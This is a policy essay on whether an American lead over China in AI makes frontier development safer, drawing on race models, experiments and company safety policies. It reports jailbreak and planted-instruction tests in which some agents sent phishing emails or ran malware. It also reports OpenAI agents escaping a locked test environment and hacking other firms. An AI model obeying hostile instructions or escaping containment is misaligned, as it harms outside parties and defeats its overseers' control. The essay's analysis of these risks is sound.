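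The Chinese government makes a similar complaint. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, states that countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against unrestrained competition in AI. A government that is behind in AI and short of chips would naturally favour such principles, but many countries in neither camp may like them too.

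Ryan proposes a United Nations process on verification, in which the most exposed countries would help set the standards. He also proposes an international body that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits this would be hard. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and withdrew from the negotiations. He concludes that work on verification should start early.

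Amodei could reply that he also wants the whole world to join eventually, and that a few like-minded countries can agree on rules much faster than the UN can. This is a good reply where speed matters and the members control what is being regulated, as they do with the most advanced chips. It is weaker for biological weapons and loss of control, where one outsider with a capable model could do enormous damage. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but even he thinks adversaries might agree on biological weapons, since dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

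### Time for safety

For readers who worry most about AI itself, the best reason to want a lead is the extra time it would give developers. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research at some point and improve themselves very quickly. Developers might then need to stop for six months to make sure they can still control their systems, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A developer two years ahead could do this and stay in front, but Aschenbrenner thinks one only two months ahead would have no margin for safety. Amodei likewise describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

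The current lead is short for this purpose. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up most or all of that. Neither Sacks nor Aschenbrenner has much evidence about whether a leader would pause, even with a two-year lead.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute, calls the entente plan a delusion. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, he says, but he considers the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because researchers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the entente scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same and both would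 cut corners, and that it hardly matters which country builds AGI if nobody controls it.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that people could lose control of AI, but they disagree with Tegmark about how likely this is and whether a race makes it much more likely. The case for racing depends heavily on the second point, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a future in which a democracy controls superintelligence is worth 100, one in which a dictatorship controls it is worth 20, and one in which nobody does is worth 0. Without a race, suppose humans have a 90% chance of keeping control and the democracy has a 60% chance of getting there first. The expected value is then about 61. If racing raises the democracy's chance to 80% but lowers the chance of keeping control to 70%, the value falls to about 59, so racing is slightly worse. If racing lowers the chance of keeping control only to 80%, the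 value rises to about 67, so racing is clearly better. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion to Tegmark's.

Tegmark proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Companies would have to meet national safety standards before release, as drug makers and aircraft manufacturers do, and AGI would have to wait until someone could quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and coordinate them later, so they would not need a grand treaty at the start. But a tool that is very good at programming would also be very good at helping to build AGI, so each country would still have to know whether the other was secretly building it. Amodei argued in January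 2026 that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, though he later called for a slowdown.

Tegmark also challenges companies to publish their plans for controlling AGI. He argues that any company with a workable plan should want its competitors to have it, since losing the race to a controlled AI is far better than losing it to an uncontrolled one. This is a good argument for publishing safety methods even if one wants to stay ahead, but it doesn't extend to capability results. A safety method that also makes a model more useful is a harder case, because publishing it would reduce the company's lead.

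### How careful American and Chinese developers are

If American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, that is another reason to want them to lead. Anthropic cites a 2025 count which found that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

It also cites CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models. CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI had the models work as agents and planted hostile instructions for them to find. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and some of them sent phishing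 emails or ran malware in the simulation. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

A difference of 94% to 8% is too large to be an accident, but it concerns a single company in 2025. CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, and the US commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service. The test therefore left out any extra filters in that service. Testing the weights this way is fair for an open-weight model, since an attacker can run them too, but it doesn't measure how well DeepSeek protects its ordinary customers.

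A newer test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), had more mixed results. The Chinese model refused most malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though it gave way sooner than closed American models when an automated system searched for new attacks. But it never refused to build working attacks on software when CAISI gave no malicious reason. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Anthropic reports that Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot, was also far more willing than American models to help with such requests. The best Chinese safeguards now seem considerably better than DeepSeek's were in 2025, though still weaker than American ones, and anyone who downloads the weights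 can remove them.

The count of three out of 13 laboratories is harder to interpret, because a company can test its models without publishing the results. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute with ties to the state, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies. It found serious risks but published most of its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Chinese regulators and companies may therefore know much more about these risks than outsiders. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published its own evaluations of frontier risks.

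DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed safety commitments in December 2024, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to those of companies elsewhere. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed these commitments in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit have fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), which also calls compliance patchy in the rest of the world.

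Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies in China were more accountable than Western ones on some measures, because of Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, together with voluntary national standards. The institute judged that companies everywhere fell short of emerging standards. By the summer of 2026 the large American companies had fuller safety frameworks, but the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that these frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

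American companies seem to have better safeguards against misuse, and they publish more about them. That is an advantage if the danger is terrorists using chatbots. But jailbreak tests are almost irrelevant to Tegmark's worry, because a model that refuses to help criminals could still escape its developer's control. Part of the reason Chinese companies spend less on safety may also be that they are behind and short of chips. In that case, the difference might shrink if they caught up, and a longer American lead might widen it.

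### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals would fail. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building a few more. With superintelligence, a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win before offering China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Anthropic makes a milder version of the argument, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

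Aschenbrenner and Ryan both appeal to the history of nuclear weapons but draw opposite lessons from it. Aschenbrenner sees a leader that offered help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for a ban on the spread of weapons, and backed the offer with American military power. Ryan emphasises that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan's reading fits the dates better. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost two decades when it and the United States agreed on the treaty in 1968. The two were rivals who could destroy each other, and they imposed the treaty mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. It is therefore a poor precedent for getting the world's second most powerful country to accept that it has lost.

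The weaker side would also have to trust the winner. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner says, nothing would stop the United States from breaking its promise later. Chinese leaders would know this when they received the offer, so they might prefer to take risks earlier. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his essays could help bring about the danger they describe, and Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same objection to the race story.

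Experience so far gives the bargaining argument little support. By Epoch AI's measure, the American lead has at times been as long as 14 months since 2023, yet the two governments had made little progress towards an agreement on frontier AI by January 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. AI was much less powerful then, so a lead may have mattered less. Chinese experts do notice when China falls behind. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. People who think their country is behind may want to negotiate, but they may also want to build more powerful AI.

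### The interests of those who argue for a lead

Many who argue for a lead would also profit from it. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese companies hardly compete outside a small group of autocracies, and American AI runs the world economy. This would be very good for Anthropic, which also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. After writing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. Tegmark compares the industry's arguments for scaling up quickly to those that tobacco and oil companies have used against regulation.

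The comparison with tobacco doesn't fit Amodei very well, since he asks for more regulation. In June he called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and for a government power to block their release. This could cost Anthropic a great deal of money, though large companies can bear such costs more easily than small ones, so the proposal isn't entirely against its interests. His views on China benefit Anthropic's business more directly. Readers who distrust the company for this reason can download R1-0528 and repeat the jailbreak test themselves. But nobody can check in the same way whether a 12 to 24 month lead would make the world safer, and Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence on that from someone else.

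## Whether being ahead makes a developer more careful

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat a lead as time that a developer can use for safety work. To use it that way, the leader must be able to slow down without losing first place, and must want to. Simple game theory supports the first condition. The evidence on the second consists of two small experiments and what American developers have done since 2023.

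*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team less likely to win, but also less likely to cause a disaster if it does.

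A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How the margin turns into safety

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the most capable team leads the second by a margin Δ. Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so the second team could cancel a margin of 0.3 by lowering its safety level by 0.3.

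The second team has two options. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. If it wants to overtake, it has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and since its AI works with that same probability, *s* − Δ is also about what it can expect from winning. It will stay behind as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as saying that *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses

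*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*.

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a margin of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a margin of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. With a margin of 0.5 or more, it chooses complete safety. At the maximum enmity of 1, margins of 0.1 and 0.4 lead to safety levels of only 0.1 and 0.4.

The leader with the small margin can't simply decide to be more careful, because the second team would then overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could expect 0.3 from waiting and almost 0.5 from overtaking with a safety level just under 0.5. The resulting AI would be safer than one built at 0.2, but the original leader would then have the same reason to cut its own precautions and retake first place. The two teams would keep undercutting each other until the safety level fell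 to 0.2.

This supports the idea of a lead as a buffer, but only the lead over the second team counts, whatever country that team is in. If Anthropic is first and OpenAI is second, a nine-month lead over Moonshot doesn't enter the formula. The paper gives all teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the second team's, not the leader's. The same lead therefore provides less safety when the second team dreads the leader's victory.

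The leader in the model uses its whole margin for safety because it has no other use for it. A real company could use the time to sell more, launch new products or get further ahead. The race in the model also ends when somebody wins, so the leader has no reason to save its margin for later, whereas Anthropic expects the competition to go on indefinitely. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, which real developers don't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The model is a good argument that a lead lets a developer be careful without losing the race, but it assumes that the leader will choose to be careful.

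### Why knowing more can be worse

The formula above applies when every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability largely decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

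If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A small cut in safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning but makes its AI slightly more dangerous if it wins. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams are therefore careful, and weak teams take more risks.

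The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

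The numbers are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or µ for real companies. But in every row the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose a safety level that suits the average case. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut its precautions, but it will win only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when µ is large. It is usually more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, because even a very capable leader then has to cut its precautions if the second team is close behind, and that is much more common. The last row, where enmity and µ are both low, is an exception.

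More teams usually make things worse, because the best of five teams is likely to have a closer rival than the best of two. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly shows that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The finding about knowledge seems to weigh against publishing frontier results, since rivals can learn from them how close they are, but it comes from a model in which teams choose once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements. Secrecy is more harmful in models where companies watch and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a company's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company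 build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

So secrecy may help if rivals will race regardless, but it does harm if they might agree not to. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Complete ignorance is no longer possible, because public rankings now compare every major model within days of its release.

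### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person running a company that was developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. (Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads.)

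In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points straight away: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 0.2 chance of ending after each one. The player whose company had gone further at the end won 100 points.

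The winner could still lose everything they had earned from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people who liked risk in a separate gambling task to play Unsafe more often, but those people didn't. The researchers chose the analyses behind the other findings after these results, so those findings are better treated as ideas to test in another experiment than as test results.

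The clearest of these findings is that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the researchers included in the calculation. Imitation may not explain all of this, since some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In a supplementary analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, when the standard is below 0.05).

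The finding that matters most to the case for a national lead is also the weakest. In one version of the analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers left out the player's first move, the estimate shrank a little and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In simpler versions that don't separate these cases, players who were ahead were also slightly more likely to play Unsafe, though not significantly so.

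The paper's title is therefore stronger than its data can support. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their results are associations, because each move depends on what happened earlier in the race. They also found that winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe is faster.

The rules of the game gave leaders a reason for caution that real developers may lack. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so players far behind could gamble at no risk, while leaders had a prize to protect. In real AI development, a company in third place could cause a disaster, and it could harm people outside the race. Every player also had a rival throughout, so the experiment can't show how a developer behaves when nobody is close.

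### The same race with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han were also part of a larger group that had seven language models play the two-player game (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). People had played Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Among the models, the figure ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

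The researchers then ran races with three to five players to see whether position mattered. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when the prompt described the company's head as fond of risk, the model played Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Another small model, GPT-5.4-nano, played Unsafe about 85% of the time under ordinary instructions, regardless of its position.

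Pham and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the reversal. Players who often play Unsafe move faster, so they tend to end up in front. The leaders then include many players who were reckless all along, even if being ahead doesn't make anyone reckless. The same problem affects the experiment with people and would affect any comparison of real companies. A developer may lead because it took less care than the others, and if so, there is little reason to expect it to become careful once ahead.

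These results provide almost no evidence about how an AI company's managers would behave, and it isn't clear that the models were playing strategically. The researchers tested one further model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. It also played differently when the researchers changed the symbols for Safe and Unsafe.

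### "Win first, tidy up later"

A government that wants a lead for the sake of safety may put off safety rules while it tries to get one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the belief that a country should do this until its lead is secure. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later". Senator Ted Cruz expressed the idea in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri sees a narrower version in Beijing, which in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept its political controls on content.

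Abiri accepts national security as the goal, but he thinks the case for relaxing safety rules to get ahead depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting there first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri notes that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had around ten times as much computing power for AI. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, published models, leaks, and researchers who change jobs. Such percentages can understate the lead, but even a lead of several months is short, and Abiri's argument doesn't depend on the lead being zero.

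He is less convincing on how much safety rules burden developers. He says companies report that good governance makes development smoother, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation. Clear rules on testing may well slow a developer very little, but Aschenbrenner's pause would delay it by six months. A lead matters only for precautions that cause long delays, since a company can take the others without being ahead.

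Supporters of a lead can answer that it doesn't have to last. A developer could use up a short lead once, at the most dangerous moment, and then be level with its rivals again. Abiri concedes that a temporary advantage might justify the sacrifice if it achieved something decisive. But this answer doesn't help a government that has promised to regulate once its lead is secure. If rivals are always a few months behind, the lead is never secure, so the government never regulates.

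How a country gets its lead also affects how much the lead can improve safety. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as a developer's capabilities stay within the range it knows how to handle, and safety research extends that range. A developer that races reaches each new level of capability sooner, so it has less time at each level to study its systems. If it gains six months by skipping six months of safety work and then pauses for six months, it has gained very little. It might gain something, because researchers can learn more about dangerous systems by studying capable ones. Restricting a rival's chips can create a lead without skipping safety work, so the objection applies less to Anthropic's argument for export controls than to Cruz's argument for light regulation.

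### What American companies have done with their lead

By Epoch AI's measure, the American lead has sometimes exceeded a year, but companies didn't use it to pause. In July 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that a pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values, as Abiri notes. This was an argument for keeping the lead, with no indication of when the country might use it up by slowing down.

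In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic had made a firmer promise to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, was rather negative about the change at first, but notes that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguards.

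The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) contains something very close to the bargain that Amodei describes. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that could help to double the pace of AI progress. There must also be "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

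This is the best evidence that a leading company is willing to use its lead to be more careful, but the promise is narrow. A company rarely has clear evidence of what its competitors will soon build, especially when they keep their best models internal. If two American companies are a few weeks apart, the promise may never apply to either of them, however far behind the Chinese companies are. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and it promises to match its competitors' safety measures if they all have strong ones. It says it doesn't go further because if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

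Anthropic has held back at least once when it was ahead. It limited the release of Mythos Preview, which cost the company sales but gave defenders time to repair their software. Supporters of a lead hope for this kind of restraint. But Anthropic delayed only a release and kept developing new models.

OpenAI paused training because of an accident, not because it was ahead. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two months later the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's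 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The timing of the calls for restraint also doesn't fit the idea of a buffer well. They were loudest in June and July 2026, just as Kimi K3 made the American lead look unusually short. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development. People in the industry seem to have reacted mainly to what their own models had started to do. A longer lead might still have made it easier to act on those worries, but one summer is too little evidence to tell.

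The signatories say that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This is a serious problem for the case for a national lead, because a company that used the lead over China to pause would first lose its place to another American company. The lead could give American companies time to be careful only if they slowed down together, through an agreement or because the government made them.

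In September 2026 the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to sign a one-page safety accord. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Basu summarised it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, said it was only "a start".

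## How a rival state may respond to a lead

A lead gives its holder time for safety work only if rivals let it keep the lead. A government in Beijing or Moscow that believes Aschenbrenner's military forecasts, or takes seriously Amodei's "eternal 1991", in which democracies hold a lasting advantage, has a reason to act against the lead while it still can.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing, using two assumptions borrowed from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about survival. The paper doesn't defend these assumptions, but argues that anyone who accepts them must also expect China to see an American superintelligence project as a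 threat to its existence, because the project could destroy China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

If China can steal the research or the model weights, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. If it can't, it may attack. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. In one war game they cite, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though the players didn't face the real risks of war.

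They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide how close it was to superintelligence, but that is very hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could win, but a race that close would leave the United States no buffer for safety.

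### How likely a war is

A race could also lead to war without anyone planning an attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, countries that fear falling behind would automate more military decisions, perhaps even the launch of nuclear weapons, and so have less time to think in a crisis. They would also find it harder to judge who was stronger, because a government can count missiles but not AI capability, and it may not know that a rival has already broken into its computers. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win. A race would make a crisis in Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

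A deliberate attack seems less likely than Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over what looks like ordinary business. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, which would remove the main reason to attack. His paper appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more people the means of destruction.

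A rival's disbelief in superintelligence won't protect the leader forever. A rival that saw the leader's AI rapidly improving itself would have good reason to take the danger seriously, and might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Publishing spectacular results could make a rival take the danger seriously sooner, because a government that has seen AI solve famous problems will find superintelligence harder to dismiss.

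### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to react to a lead and want to base a system of deterrence on that reaction. They call the system mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this system, a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is complete. The three believe the superpowers are already in this position. Alexandr Wang is the executive who told the president that America must win the "AI War", and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

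They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to spoil Iran's uranium enrichment.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. The rival bombs the data centres.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

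Deterrence of this kind works only if a rival can recognise a dangerous project in time and damage it, and if the owner can't protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to agree not to build such protected sites, to put large data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them.

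If superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", as some writers argue, then a long lead is dangerous to the country that has it. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might well count as large. The United States thought in a similar way in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

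The biggest weakness of the plan is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. In nuclear deterrence the trigger is an attack, which is hard to miss. A bid for dominance in AI is harder to recognise, because the data centres that run chatbots can also run automated AI research, and AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies. A rival would have to decide when ordinary progress had become such a bid, and it might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

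*Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and deterrence would become very unstable. Each improvement in a company's security would then make war more likely, though it also keeps model weights away from terrorists.

The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a clear escalation ladder that both sides know, and a United States that accepts its own vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It recommends that the United States deter theft and sabotage of its AI systems by threatening sanctions and other penalties, and that the public version of the policy be deliberately less specific than the secret one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr rejects threats of preventive war and proposes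 mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

A rival state would plausibly try sabotage if it were frightened enough, but the threat of sabotage seems much less likely to keep the peace.

### Signals of restraint

The United States could also try to make its lead less frightening to rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how it could convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They recommend this because it would serve American interests, since a war with China would be extremely costly even if the United States won. They also argue that the problem remains even when private companies hold the lead. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

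Patell and Guest describe the situation as a game with three steps.

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, both sides suffer and the game ends.
3. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

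A rival must decide whether to attack before it can see how the leader will use its advantage. Every leader wants to look restrained to prevent an attack, and an aggressive leader wants this even more because it hopes to dominate the rival later.

The leader can send four kinds of signal, which differ in when it pays for them.

| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example | What the rival needs to see |
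|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, with a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | The pledge and the law |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large one-off research effort to make AI models obey rules on sovereignty | The spending |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | A permanent research staff for the same purpose | The continued spending |
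| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | AI chips kept in a foreign country, which can seize or destroy them | The chips abroad, and how many the leader has elsewhere |

A hypothetical example shows why sunk costs fail as signals of restraint. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that dominating the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and gain the 50. An aggressive leader would therefore send any signal that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

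Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize the abuse itself. If a leader would lose at least 50 by breaking its word, even an aggressive one has nothing to gain from doing so, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that dominates the world has little need for a good reputation. Powerful AI might also make the United States so rich that it could write off the chips, or so strong that it could take them back by force.

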